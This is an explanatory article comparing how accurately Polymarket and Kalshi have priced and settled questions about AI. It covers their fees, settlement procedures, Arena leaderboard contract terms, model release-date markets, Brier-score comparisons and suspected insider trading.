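# Polymarket and Kalshi on AI Questions: How Accurate Each Has Been, 2023–2026

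## How the two exchanges price and settle questions about AI

Kalshi and Polymarket are prediction markets, exchanges where people trade contracts tied to future events. Most of the trading is on sport, but both also list questions about artificial intelligence, such as which company's model will lead a public ranking on a given date, when a new model will come out, or whether OpenAI will announce artificial general intelligence (AGI). News outlets increasingly quote the prices as probabilities. How well a price reflects the probability of an event depends partly on trading costs and partly on who decides whether the event happened. The two exchanges differ in both.

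### From price to probability

An event contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose a trader pays $30 for 100 Yes contracts, at 30 cents each, on whether a company will lead an AI ranking at the end of the month. She collects $100 if the company leads and loses her $30 if it does not. Over many such bets, she would break even if the event happened 30% of the time, so traders read the 30-cent price as an implied probability of 30%. The matching No contract, which pays $1 if the company does not lead, costs about 70 cents.

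In practice a contract has two prices at any moment. The highest offer to buy (the bid) might be 28 cents and the lowest offer to sell (the ask) 32. Analysts usually take the midpoint as the probability, as the magazine Asterisk (2026) did in an analysis of both exchanges, but a trader in a hurry cannot buy there. She pays the ask, plus a fee. Both exchanges use the same formula for it:

fee = rate × C × P × (1 − P)

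Here C is the number of contracts and P is the price in dollars, so the fee is highest when the price is 50 cents and shrinks as the price approaches $0 or $1. In *Trading Fees*, a 2022 filing with its regulator, Kalshi gave its general rate as 0.07, with the fee rounded up to the next cent. 0xinsider's *Kalshi fees explained* reports matching figures from the February 2026 schedule. Polymarket now uses a rate of 0.05 in its Tech category, the most natural one for AI contracts.

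| Buying 100 Yes contracts at an ask of 32 cents | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $32.00 | $32.00 |
| Fee | $1.53 | $1.09 |
| Chance of the event at which the buyer breaks even | 33.5% | 33.1% |

A trader who thinks the contract is overpriced can instead buy No at 72 cents. After paying the fee, she gains on average only if the true chance of the event is below about 27%. A trader whose estimate is between 27% and 33% therefore has no reason to take either standing offer, so the midpoint can stay at 30% even if the best-informed people believe 28% or 32%. Trading costs alone may explain a difference of two or three points between the two exchanges on the same AI question.

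The gap between bid and ask also tends to widen where few people trade. Orrery's *Resolution Risk*, a site that tracks settlement terms, listed what appeared to be a Polymarket contract on whether the next Claude Opus model would debut with a score of at least 55% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult reasoning test. The contract was priced at 27 cents, and traders had put $35.71 into it over the previous 24 hours. A price based on so little trading may reflect the opinion of one or two people, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the view of a crowd.

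### Who trades, at what cost, and how much

Kalshi launched in July 2021 as a US exchange regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives. According to Kalshi's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it verifies every applicant's identity and bars people with inside information about an event from trading on it. Polymarket runs on cryptocurrency and has historically operated offshore, where traders can be anonymous, identified only by a digital wallet. It now also has an American arm, Polymarket US, which holds the same class of CFTC licence as Kalshi. Anonymity makes insider trading easier. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (January 2026), argued that insider trading is bad for other traders but should only make prices more accurate.

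For most of the period, Polymarket was also the cheaper place to correct a wrong price on AI. Coinlive reported that Polymarket charged fees only on crypto and sports contracts before 30 March 2026. It then applied a rate of 0.04 to Tech, and gave notice that its fees would change again on 20 November. These changes take the fee on 100 AI contracts at 30 cents from nothing to 84 cents and then to $1.05, against $1.47 under Kalshi's formula. Polymarket charges nothing to traders who post an offer and wait for someone to accept it, while Kalshi charges them about a quarter of its normal rate, according to River Markets' *Kalshi fees*. These sums are small and matter mainly for comparing prices from 2025 with prices from late 2026, because Polymarket's cost advantage has narrowed.

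Kalshi is the larger exchange by published trading volume. It recorded nearly $18 billion of trading in May 2026, according to The Paypers' *Kalshi develops AI agent to test prediction market contracts*. Sacra's *Polymarket's 0.3% Blended Take* puts Polymarket at roughly $8.9 billion for the same month, though the two figures may not count trades in the same way. Neither total shows much about trading in AI contracts. Kalshi's trading came to $39.7 billion over the twelve months ending in February 2026, and River Markets estimates that about 87% of it was on sport. Asterisk found that sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections made up over 80% of Polymarket's volume.

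### How Kalshi settles a contract

The terms of every Kalshi contract name the source that will determine the outcome, such as a government agency, a sports league or a published ranking. When the contract expires, Kalshi waits for data from that source and applies the written rules to it, according to its *Market Outcomes*. Most contracts settle within hours, often about three, according to Kalshi's *Market FAQs*, and the markets team finalises the result.

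The Paypers, drawing on a June 2026 Bloomberg report, says that one Kalshi employee enters an outcome and a second determines it independently. Harrison, an internal tool that Kalshi built on Anthropic's Claude model, then checks whether both answers match the one it suggests, but on this account people still make the decision. Harder cases, such as a Supreme Court ruling, go to a further review that can include the chief regulatory officer. Much of Harrison's work comes before trading opens, when it looks for ambiguities in draft contracts. It is somewhat awkward for a Claude-based tool to check contracts on whether Claude has beaten its rivals, but when a contract depends on a public ranking, the tool has little room to favour any company, and two employees have already looked up the answer.

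If the outcome remains in doubt, Kalshi's *Rulebook* (2024) provides for an Outcome Review Committee. Shepstone (2026), in *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, describes it as a committee of the board whose decisions are binding. Rule 6.3(c) also lets the exchange settle an unresolvable contract at its last traded price. Traders can ask for a settlement but cannot force a review or appeal to anyone independent. In January 2026 Kalshi misgraded several contracts on how many games American football teams would win. According to Shepstone, it paid the winners in full only after a writer's coverage had drawn more than a million views.

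The most instructive Kalshi dispute for AI contracts was over the size of the Oscars television audience. Kalshi had promised to settle the contract once a major news source published the number. The New York Times published a preliminary figure within minutes of the ceremony, without labelling it preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi paid out on the first figure, and the traders who had forecast the true audience lost their money. Astral Codex Ten lists this as a case of ambiguous rules, which seems fair. AI rankings are also published numbers that their operators can revise, so contracts on them could have the same problem.

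### How Polymarket settles a contract

On its international exchange Polymarket leaves the decision to a system called the UMA oracle, after a cryptocurrency of that name. Polymarket's documentation sets out the steps:

1. Anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. A wrong or premature proposal costs the proposer the bond.
2. For two hours anyone may challenge the proposal by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the contract settles.
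3. A challenge opens a second round, with a new proposal and a new chance to dispute it.
4. A second challenge sends the question to the people who hold UMA tokens. They have 24 to 48 hours for debate and about 48 hours to vote. A disputed settlement takes four to six days in all.

Shepstone estimates that about 98.5% of contracts settle without a vote. Polymarket US doesn't use votes at all. Its own markets team decides, much as Kalshi's does, so an AI contract there could in principle settle differently from the matching contract on Polymarket's exchange abroad.

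Voters have no duty to be honest, so the system tries to give them a financial incentive to be. Holders stake their tokens on an answer, and those on the losing side forfeit some to the winners. Each voter therefore wants to vote as the others will, and the truth is the obvious answer for strangers to converge on. Alexander, who explains this logic in Astral Codex Ten, adds that voters also have a longer-term incentive, because the tokens lose value if people stop trusting the oracle. Polymarket can also publish a clarification during a dispute, and voters almost always follow it, so its staff have more influence than the word "decentralised" suggests.

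Critics object that a few token holders can outvote everyone else. In June 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reported that nine holders controlled half the voting power in a dispute over whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran met a contract's requirement of a "permanent" end to hostilities. Shepstone estimates that a majority of all UMA tokens would cost roughly $22 million, at a time when Polymarket held about $330 million of its users' money. Buying that many tokens would push the price up, but an attacker would need only half of the tokens used to vote. In July 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

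Alexander is less critical, writing in Astral Codex Ten that his impression was that the exchanges had handled disputed cases "as well as possible". He noted that Polymarket settles about a thousand contracts a month and Kalshi closer to five thousand, so a few are bound to go wrong. He was writing in January about disputes in general and did not discuss the concentration of votes. He also acknowledged one real breakdown, a March 2025 contract on whether Ukraine would agree to an American minerals deal, which settled as Yes although no deal existed. By his account, a group of Yes holders pushed the vote through while Polymarket's staff were out of the office. An employee objected with two minutes left, too late to change the voters' minds, and the company then changed its own position to match the vote. Shepstone instead emphasizes the role of a single large holder who cast five million tokens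 through three accounts, about a quarter of the vote.

In either version, the penalty for losing voters gave no protection, because it falls on whoever is in the minority, right or wrong. This weakness remains even though disputes have generally been handled well. It should matter least for AI contracts that depend on a number anyone can look up, but it could matter a good deal for one on whether OpenAI has "announced AGI", because a large holder could argue over what the phrase means.

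A price is a forecast of how the exchange will settle the contract, which usually but not always matches what happened. In February 2026, the two exchanges settled contracts on the same question differently. Both had listed contracts on whether Cardi B would perform at the Super Bowl halftime show. She came on stage and danced, but it was unclear whether she sang. Polymarket paid Yes holders the full dollar, while Kalshi invoked Rule 6.3(c) and paid 26 cents on Yes and 74 cents on No. Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) called Kalshi's payment essentially a refund, but *It's Not on the House*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, notes that it ignored what each trader had paid. Anyone scoring the exchanges' accuracy would count the Polymarket contract as a Yes but would have no outcome to record for Kalshi's.

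### Calibration and the Brier score

Two measures recur in arguments about accuracy. Calibration is the agreement between stated chances and observed frequencies: of all the contracts that trade at 70 cents, about 70% should pay out. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. For N forecasts,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the forecast probability and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Say an exchange gave one event a 70% chance and it happened, and gave another 20% and it did not. The squared gaps are (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, and the score is their average, 0.065. Lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

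An exchange's prices can be perfectly calibrated and still give readers almost no information. If any of ten companies might lead a ranking, an exchange could price each company's contract at 10 cents. One in ten contracts would pay out, so calibration would be perfect every month, but the prices wouldn't show which company was ahead. Their Brier score would be 0.09, which looks respectable only because nine of the ten contracts were certain to fail. An exchange that put 82% on the eventual leader and 2% on each of the others would score 0.0036.

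Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore hard to compare. Asterisk addressed this by following similar contracts on a single exchange over time. Scores also depend on when prices are measured. Most prices move towards 0 or 1 as the answer becomes obvious, so an exchange scored on its closing prices will look very accurate. Asterisk instead used prices from 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement.

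Measuring calibration also requires many contracts. If an exchange prices ten contracts at 70 cents and those odds are exactly right, anywhere from five to nine could easily pay out. Contracts on the same company in successive months provide even less evidence, because one long lead can decide several of them.

### When the AI questions arrived

In November 2024, Kalshi opened its market on which company has the best AI model. Its prices on that question can be compared directly with Polymarket's only from then on.

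There have been few AI contracts since then. Asterisk reviewed both exchanges from January 2024 to 8 March 2026, excluding categories it judged never useful, and found a few dozen markets tracking AI, with $25 million bet on which laboratories would have the top models on certain dates. Contracts tracking risks such as wars and epidemics had drawn $3.8 billion. The article, whose author runs a company that sells a rival product, AI forecasting, judged the AI markets too poor in quality to help anyone make a decision and singled out Kalshi's weekly "Best AIs" contracts as too short-term. A few dozen markets divided between two exchanges are too few to draw a reliable calibration curve for either, and in so small a sample a single disputed settlement can change the score.

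## Which company has the best AI model: the monthly leaderboard markets

The monthly markets on the best AI model are the longest series of AI questions listed on both exchanges. Both exchanges settle them using the Arena leaderboard, a public ranking formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. In practice, "best" means the model whose answers Arena's users like most, under a specific ranking setting at a specific hour.

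### How Arena ranks models

An Arena user asks a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into scores on the Elo scale, which chess also uses. Only the gap between two scores matters. If model A leads model B by d points,

chance that a user prefers A's answer = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means that users prefer the higher-scoring model about 64% of the time, but the leading models are usually much closer. For the week of 9–15 November 2026, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a summary of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,526 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fourth with 1,507. Users would prefer Carbon to Opus about 53% of the time. Google's older Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,522, close enough that the site treated the two Gemini models as joint first. Arena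 ranks a new model only after it has collected enough votes, so one released in the last days of a month may arrive too late to affect that month's contracts.

Because the gaps are small, Arena has also published a rank that allows for error, called Rank (UB). A model's Rank (UB) is one plus the number of models whose error ranges lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place.

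People also tend to favour long answers with headings, lists and bold type. Style control estimates how much these features sway the votes and removes their effect from the scores. Arena shows the adjusted ranking by default, but the main monthly contracts on both exchanges use the ranking without style control, so a model keeps any advantage it gains from length and formatting.

### The December 2026 rules

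Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* sets out the terms of its named-model contracts, and DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) describes the December rules on both exchanges.

| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Yes pays if | the named model ranks first | any eligible model from the company ranks first |
| Ranking | Arena text, style control removed | Arena text, style control removed |
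| Check on 31 December | 10 a.m. Eastern | noon Eastern |
| First criterion | Rank (UB) | Rank column |
| First tiebreaker | Arena score | Arena score, including unrounded values |
| Further tiebreakers | more votes, then earlier release | alphabetical order of companies |
| Exclusions | none stated | models marked AutoEval |
| If Arena is offline | Kalshi decides under its rulebook | first check after it returns; "Other" if it never does |

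The exchanges' different ranking criteria should usually produce the same winner. The model with the highest score always has a Rank (UB) of 1, because no rival's error range can lie wholly above its own. Kalshi's first two steps therefore always pick that model, and Polymarket's should do the same. The exchanges could still disagree if models from two companies tied for the highest rounded score. Polymarket would then compare the decimals, while Kalshi might go straight to the number of votes, since its terms don't mention unrounded scores. They could also disagree if a new leader appeared between 10 a.m. and noon.

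Polymarket breaks ties alphabetically, which is arbitrary, and it has changed which names it sorts. In December 2024 it sorted by model name, according to the rules in Struct's *will chatgpt have the top ai model on december 31*, so ChatGPT would have won a tie with Claude or Gemini. By August 2025 it sorted by company name, which put OpenAI behind Anthropic and Google.

What the contracts cover matters much more. On 24 November 2026, DeFi Rate found three Google models at the top of the relevant ranking: Carbon with 1,539 points, Argon with 1,528 and the new Gemini 4 Neon with 1,523. If Neon had overtaken Carbon, a trader holding Google on Polymarket would have lost nothing, while one holding Carbon on Kalshi would have lost the whole stake. Adding up Kalshi's prices for Google's models doesn't solve this, because Kalshi may not list every model that could win.

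Kalshi also has a company-level series (KXLLM1), which DeFi Rate's comparison leaves out. The brokerage Robinhood offers such contracts to its customers, and its *Best AI in Jan 2026* shows Gemini at 97 cents, ChatGPT at 2 and Claude at 1, with style control removed and the same tiebreakers as the named-model contracts. These contracts match Polymarket's much more closely because the winner on both exchanges is a company's model family, though the check time and the last tiebreakers may still differ.

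Polymarket has also listed named-model contracts, which are another possible match for Kalshi's. The rules for one on 8 May 2026, given in Accrue's *best ai model on may 8 style control off*, include an "Other" option that pays if an unlisted model wins. Kalshi's named-model terms have no such option, so all its listed contracts can resolve to No.

### GPT-5 and the August 2025 market

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Arena announced the same day that GPT-5 ranked first for text, yet on Polymarket the chance that Google would have the best model at the end of August jumped from about 25% to about 80%.

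The rules, reproduced in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, explain why. The contract used the ranking with style control off, where Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model already on the market, had 1,471 points and GPT-5 had 1,462. Google would also have won a tie, because its name comes first alphabetically. OpenAI therefore needed to gain at least ten points in just over three weeks or release a better model.

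The jump can be explained without assuming that GPT-5 was the worse model or that traders expected Google to release Gemini 3 within the month. Many readers saw only the graph, and some drew one of those conclusions. Arena's default ranking had GPT-5 ahead, so the market price conflicted with Arena's front page. The size of the jump was also misleading. Gemini's nine-point lead meant that users preferred its answers about 51% of the time, but even a small lead can make a company a strong favourite when little time is left for the order to change.

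Some commentators who had read the rules still concluded from the price that GPT-5 had disappointed. They reasoned that traders had given Google only a 25% chance before the launch, even though the rules favoured it, so they must have expected GPT-5 to lead without style control as well. This argument is reasonable if the traders knew the rules, but if some had backed OpenAI without noticing the style-control clause, part of the jump came from their discovering it. The price history is consistent with both explanations. In either case, the disappointment concerned one measure of users' preferences and is little evidence of GPT-5's ability at, say, coding or mathematics.

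Google won the August contract, so the 25% price before the launch has a Brier score of 0.56 and the 80% price after it scores 0.04. Most of the improvement came from traders reading a published ranking correctly.

Kalshi's prices moved in the same direction that week, but the ones on record are for which AI would be best at the end of the year. blocmates' *59% of Kalshi Traders Bet Gemini Will Outshine ChatGPT and Grok* (2025) reported that Gemini had risen from nearly 50% to 59%, while ChatGPT had fallen from 25.4% to 19% and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, from 18.8% to 13%. A smaller rise makes sense when rivals have almost five months to release something new. The headline also mistakes a price of 59 cents for the share of traders who backed Gemini. One large trader can move a price as far as many small ones.

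The following month, Polymarket ran a parallel market with style control on. Google won that one too, according to Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?*, but traders put only $302,000 into it, about a tenth of the main market's volume.

### Results from August 2025 to October 2026

DeFi Rate compiled the results and volumes below from the two exchanges' data. The Kalshi columns cover its named-model contracts only.

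| Month | Kalshi winner | Kalshi volume ($m) | Polymarket winner | Polymarket volume ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | gemini-2.5-pro | 0.29 | Google | 7.5 |
| Sep 2025 | gemini-2.5-pro | 0.09 | Google | 2.9 |
| Oct 2025 | gemini-2.5-pro | 0.28 | Google | 4.7 |
| Nov 2025 | gemini-3-pro | 0.81 | Google | 7.5 |
| Dec 2025 | gemini-3-pro | 0.47 | Google | 36.3 |
| Jan 2026 | gemini-3-pro | 1.54 | Google | 29.0 |
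| Feb 2026 | claude-opus-4-6 | 3.23 | Anthropic | 22.5 |
| Mar 2026 | claude-opus-4-6-thinking | 0.56 | Anthropic | 16.2 |
| Apr 2026 | claude-opus-4-6-thinking | 1.41 | Anthropic | 21.1 |
| May 2026 | claude-opus-4-6-thinking | 0.90 | Anthropic | 11.9 |
| Jun 2026 | claude-opus-4-6-thinking | 0.06 | Anthropic | 22.3 |
| Jul 2026 | none listed | 1.69 | Anthropic | 8.2 |
| Aug 2026 | claude-opus-5-max | 0.16 | Anthropic | 3.3 |
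| Sep 2026 | none listed | 0.25 | Anthropic | 4.2 |
| Oct 2026 | none listed | 0.10 | Google | 4.2 |

In 12 of the 15 months, the winning model on Kalshi came from the company that won on Polymarket. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because both exchanges settled their markets from the same web page, checked about two hours apart. It mainly shows that the lead did not pass to another company between the two checks. The leading company changed only twice over the period, which matters when comparing the prices with a simple baseline.

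In July, September and October 2026, every model that Kalshi had listed lost. Kalshi's No settlements were correct for the models it named, so the exchanges did not contradict each other, but its list could not fully show which company would lead. July was also the second-busiest month for these contracts, with $1.69 million traded. A few days later, Robinhood's *Best AI this week* (2026) showed Claude at 98 cents in the company-level contract for 10 August. Kalshi's traders had a clear view of which company was ahead, but they could not fully express it through the named-model contracts.

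On November 24, 2026, Polymarket's market for that month priced Google at 97.25% and Anthropic at 1.45%. Google models held the top three places, so the main risk was that a rival would release a strong new model that gathered votes within six days. Polymarket's and Kalshi's November markets had together drawn about $1.95 million.

Over the 15 months in the table, Polymarket's volume was about $202 million and Kalshi's was about $12 million. Polymarket's volume was probably larger, but the ratio of 17 to 1 is not a reliable measure of the difference. DeFi Rate counts each Kalshi contract at its face value of $1 but takes Polymarket's total as the exchange reports it. Asterisk's total of $25 million for both exchanges is also far below the $110 million that DeFi Rate gives for Polymarket alone from August 2025 to February 2026. Sources disagree even about single contracts. For Polymarket's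 contract on whether Mistral, a French company, would lead in November 2025, Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November?* shows $2.7 million, while Struct's *will mistral have the best ai model at the end of november* shows $293,000.

Much of the volume also went to companies with almost no chance. PolymarketScan's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025?* counted $31.1 million across the nine contracts in Polymarket's end-of-2025 market. The largest share, $8.7 million, was on Microsoft, which was trading at 0.1%. Google's contract had $4.2 million, according to *Will Tencent have the top AI model on December 31?* on Polyguana, an archive of settled markets. Some traders may have been buying No on Microsoft at 99.9 cents for a tiny but nearly certain profit. Such trades add to the total but don't help anyone judge whether Google or OpenAI will lead.

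### The year-end 2025 markets

The markets for the end of 2025 opened about a year ahead, so they test the exchanges on a harder forecast. Kalshi's opened in November 2024 with ChatGPT as the clear favourite, according to Kubinec's article *Prediction markets* in the newsletter The Deep View. A week into January 2025, Polymarket had Google at 36%, OpenAI at 33%, xAI at 12% and Anthropic at 10%, according to figures recorded at the time in the play-money question *What organization will top the LLM leaderboards on LMArena* (2025).

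In March, around the release of Grok 3, Kalshi's traders made Grok the favourite for two weeks, at 35%. By August they priced Gemini at 59%, and its price passed 91% soon after Google released Gemini 3 in November. Two later Robinhood snapshots showed prices of 88 cents (*Best AI at the end of 2025*) and 98 cents. On Polymarket, the last trades on Google were at 99.9 cents, according to Struct's *which company has best ai model end of 2025*, and the contract settled Yes on 31 December.

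Polymarket's January price was modestly better than Kalshi's opening price, but it came about two months later, so it does not show that Polymarket's traders were better informed. The surviving prices from the two platforms rarely fall on the same day. In hindsight, Kalshi's traders seem to have overreacted in the Grok episode, although a 35% chance is not a confident prediction and xAI was improving quickly.

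The Kalshi and Polymarket contracts also had different terms. If two models tied under Rank (UB), every Kalshi contract would settle No. A contract on the company with the highest score could therefore fail to pay out if the company's lead was within the margin of error, so a careful trader should have paid less for Gemini on Kalshi than for Google on Polymarket. Kalshi's terms also removed style control, while Polymarket's had no such clause and pointed to Arena's ordinary text ranking. In August 2025 those two rankings had different leaders. Kalshi's separate December contract on gemini-3-pro paid out, which confirms that Google had the top model but not that its lead was large enough to avoid a tie.

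The next round of long-range prices did worse. In December 2025, Kubinec reported that Polymarket gave Google a 74% chance of leading at the end of March 2026 and a 65% chance for the end of June. Anthropic led on both dates. Both misses came from a single change of leader in February, so they are weak evidence of overconfidence.

### False price gaps

Prices on the two exchanges can seem to disagree when they are for different dates. In August 2025 Google was at about 80% on Polymarket and 59% on Kalshi, but the Polymarket price was for the end of August and the Kalshi price was for the end of December, so they could both have been accurate.

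In June 2026, an odds page reported 27% for Kalshi and 35% for Polymarket by averaging contracts with different deadlines and subjects, so neither figure was the probability of any event. Averaging within a single market is also flawed, because if 12 companies' prices add up to $1, the average is about 8% whichever company is ahead. Adding more long shots to the list lowers it.

Contracts with similar titles can also have different terms. Kalshi's *TOPAI* pays if a company has the sole top-ranked model on any day before the deadline. Several companies can do this in the same year, so their prices can correctly add up to more than $1. Because any day counts, a company's price should usually be higher than in a contract on which company leads on one fixed date.

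These mistakes can cost traders money. Someone who thinks Google is too cheap on one exchange and too expensive on the other might buy Yes on Gemini 4 Carbon at Kalshi and No on Google at Polymarket. If Gemini 4 Neon finishes first, both bets lose.

### Disputes over Arena contracts

There is no documented formal dispute over how either exchange settled an Arena contract. The closest case is a clarification Kalshi issued on 14 March 2024 for its end-of-2024 market, quoted in the play-money question *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?* Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 were then tied for first with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Kalshi explained that the contract depended on Arena's rank column, not the underlying score, so a tie between the two companies would settle No for both. A tie between two models from the same company would still settle Yes for that company.

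The clarification came nine months before the deadline, which gave traders time to adjust, but it could have changed the value of contracts they already held. Kalshi's later monthly terms avoid this problem by using the score to break ties.

The terms also cover revised figures, which caused the Oscars dispute. Kalshi ignores any revision Arena makes after the contract expires, so traders could lose money on an incorrect ranking even if Arena corrected it an hour after the check.

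## Release dates, company milestones and AGI announcements

Contracts on when a company will release a model, list its shares or announce AGI depend on decisions made inside that company, so employees may know the answer before other traders do. Because a company can rename or cancel a product, the wording of these contracts also matters more than that of leaderboard contracts, which settle on a known date from a published table.

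### GPT-5 and Gemini 3

In the week OpenAI released GPT-5, Polymarket's traders put the chance of a release by Sunday 10 August 2025 at 75%, according to Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* (2025). OpenAI released it that Thursday. The odds had been rising since OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman talked about the model on a podcast and on X, and the press had published leaks, so traders were partly responding to public hints. The same article reported a 74% chance that OpenAI would release a web browser in 2025. OpenAI released one, Atlas, that October.

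A separate contract on whether GPT-5 would be released by 15 August drew $1 million from 1,104 traders, and Struct shows its last trades at 99.9 cents. That price is not evidence that traders predicted the release, because trading almost certainly continued after it.

Gemini 3 attracted far more money. Accrue's *Gemini 3.0 released by...?* lists $16.4 million across eight Polymarket contracts. Google released the model as a preview on 18 November 2025, which counted as a release because the rules accepted an open beta but not a private one. The same launch date settled all eight contracts, so they amount to roughly one forecast for judging accuracy.

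### The Gemini 3.5 Pro delay

For Google's next release, a contract's outcome could depend on the model name in its terms. Polymarket's contract covered any product named Gemini 3.5, according to the rules in Accrue's *Gemini 3.5 released by May 31?*. The version with a 30 April deadline correctly ended near zero after $157,000 of trading, according to Struct. On 19 May 2026, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller and faster model, to the general public (Willison, 2026, *Gemini 3.5 Flash*), which met the terms of the 31 May contract. Kalshi's contract was on the flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google had not released. Someone who bought Yes on both exchanges, thinking the contracts were the same, could have won on Polymarket and lost on Kalshi.

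Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in May that the Pro model would arrive in June. Polymarket had a contract closer to Kalshi's, on the next Gemini model labelled "Pro". On 13 June its traders gave an 87% chance of a release by 30 June and 97% by 31 July, according to Polymarket's *Next Google Gemini Pro Model released by...?* Google released no such model, and on 16 July Bloomberg reported that the company was months behind schedule, according to PYMNTS's *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals* (2026).

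Traders responded by moving their expected release date back a few weeks. Orrery's *Will the next Google Gemini Pro model be released by June 19* shows that on 23 July the price was 6 cents for release by the end of the month and 62 cents for release by 7 August. Traders were therefore putting more than half of the probability on the first week of August. In early August, Kalshi's contract on the release of Gemini 3.5 Pro before 16 August traded near 76 cents. Google had already released Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July, according to Park's (2026) *Google Drops Three Gemini Models, But 3.5 Pro Is Still MIA*, so the price suggests that traders did not think a Flash model counted.

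Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro, though there was some reason to expect that it would. In July, a user posted screenshots that appeared to show the model on Arena for about half an hour before it disappeared, according to *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The article mainly reported, on 11 August, that the research firm SemiAnalysis believed Google might have shelved the model. Google cancelled it and launched Gemini 4 Argon instead at the end of September, according to The News International's *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026).

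The outcomes in this table follow from the companies' releases. The last column is each forecast's contribution to a Brier score.

| Forecast | Exchange | When priced | Price | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 by 10 August 2025 | Polymarket | early August 2025 | 75% | Yes | 0.06 |
| OpenAI browser in 2025 | Polymarket | early August 2025 | 74% | Yes | 0.07 |
| New Gemini Pro by 30 June 2026 | Polymarket | 13 June | 87% | No | 0.76 |
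| New Gemini Pro by 31 July 2026 | Polymarket | 13 June | 97% | No | 0.94 |
| New Gemini Pro by 7 August 2026 | Polymarket | 23 July | 62% | No | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro before 16 August 2026 | Kalshi | early August | 76% | No | 0.58 |

The four failures all come from one delay, so averaging the column would exaggerate how often traders get release dates wrong. The average also would not show which exchange is better, because Kalshi's one price was for a later deadline and a narrower product than Polymarket's. The episode suggests that traders on both exchanges put too much weight on a company's stated plans and were slow to consider that the model might never come out. A 97% price leaves only a 3% chance of any delay or cancellation, and software projects run late more often than that.

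A trader who foresaw the delay could still have misjudged the contract because of the model's name. The rules in Orrery's *Next Google Gemini Pro Model released on...?* required the label "Pro" and gave "gemini-4.0-pro-preview" as an example of what might qualify. Google named its new flagship Argon and opened it to everyone on 13 October, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). That launch did not clearly satisfy a contract on the next Gemini Pro.

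### Suspected insider trading

Digital Money Box noted that large purchases from new accounts before the GPT-5 launch led to speculation that insiders were buying. People suspected insiders again in December 2025, when a group of traders together made more than $10,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Kubinec, citing a report by The Information, doubted that anything improper had happened, because an OpenAI employee would be risking a very valuable job for a few thousand dollars.

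That point is fair for a well-paid employee trading under her own name, but weaker for an anonymous trader or an employee's friend. Still, the winnings aren't strong evidence of inside knowledge, because OpenAI releases models often and some people will guess a date correctly.

Suppose a contract on a release this week trades at 40 cents, and an employee knows the launch is on Thursday. She buys 1,000 Yes contracts at an average of 60 cents each, which pushes the price up to 80 cents and makes it a better forecast. She pays $600 and collects $1,000 after the launch. Her $400 profit comes from the people who sold to her, whose estimates may have been reasonable given what the public knew.

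If those sellers keep losing to insiders on their standing offers, they may leave a wider gap between the bid and the ask, or stop trading, which makes it more expensive for everyone else to correct a wrong price. Insider trading could therefore make release-date prices more accurate in the last few days but less accurate months earlier, when the company itself may not know the date. Pichai presumably had better information in May than anyone on Polymarket, but his June date was still wrong.

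Some companies value what their employees know about schedules. Kubinec reports that Google and Anthropic have run internal play-money prediction markets on questions such as when a team will finish a project.

Kalshi's ban on insider trading and its identity checks make it a riskier place to use inside information than Polymarket's international exchange, but they do not prevent insider trading altogether. In July 2026 Fortune published a report that a White House teleprompter operator accused of profiting on Kalshi no longer worked for the government, and in August it reported a crackdown by the exchange. By then the US Justice Department and the CFTC were coordinating enforcement against insider trading, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *2026 Mid-Year Prediction Market Report* (2026). If enforcement mostly reaches traders whose identities are known, Polymarket's prices may move earlier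 than Kalshi's before a launch, but the GPT-5 and December cases are too ambiguous to show that they do.

### Restructuring and acquisitions

OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, turning its business into a for-profit public benefit corporation. Kubinec reports that traders had given it only a 24% chance of abandoning its non-profit structure, and counts the outcome as a surprise to them. Kubinec doesn't name the exchange, so the miss can't be counted against either Polymarket or Kalshi. It may not have been a complete miss, because a non-profit foundation still controls the new corporation, and whether OpenAI had abandoned the old structure would depend on the contract's exact terms.

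In December 2025 Polymarket's traders gave Anthropic a 36% chance of being bought by the end of 2026 and OpenAI 29%. Kubinec thought these prices were a sign of irrational trading, given how much a buyer would have to pay. He was probably right, since very few buyers could have afforded either company and competition authorities would have examined any bid.

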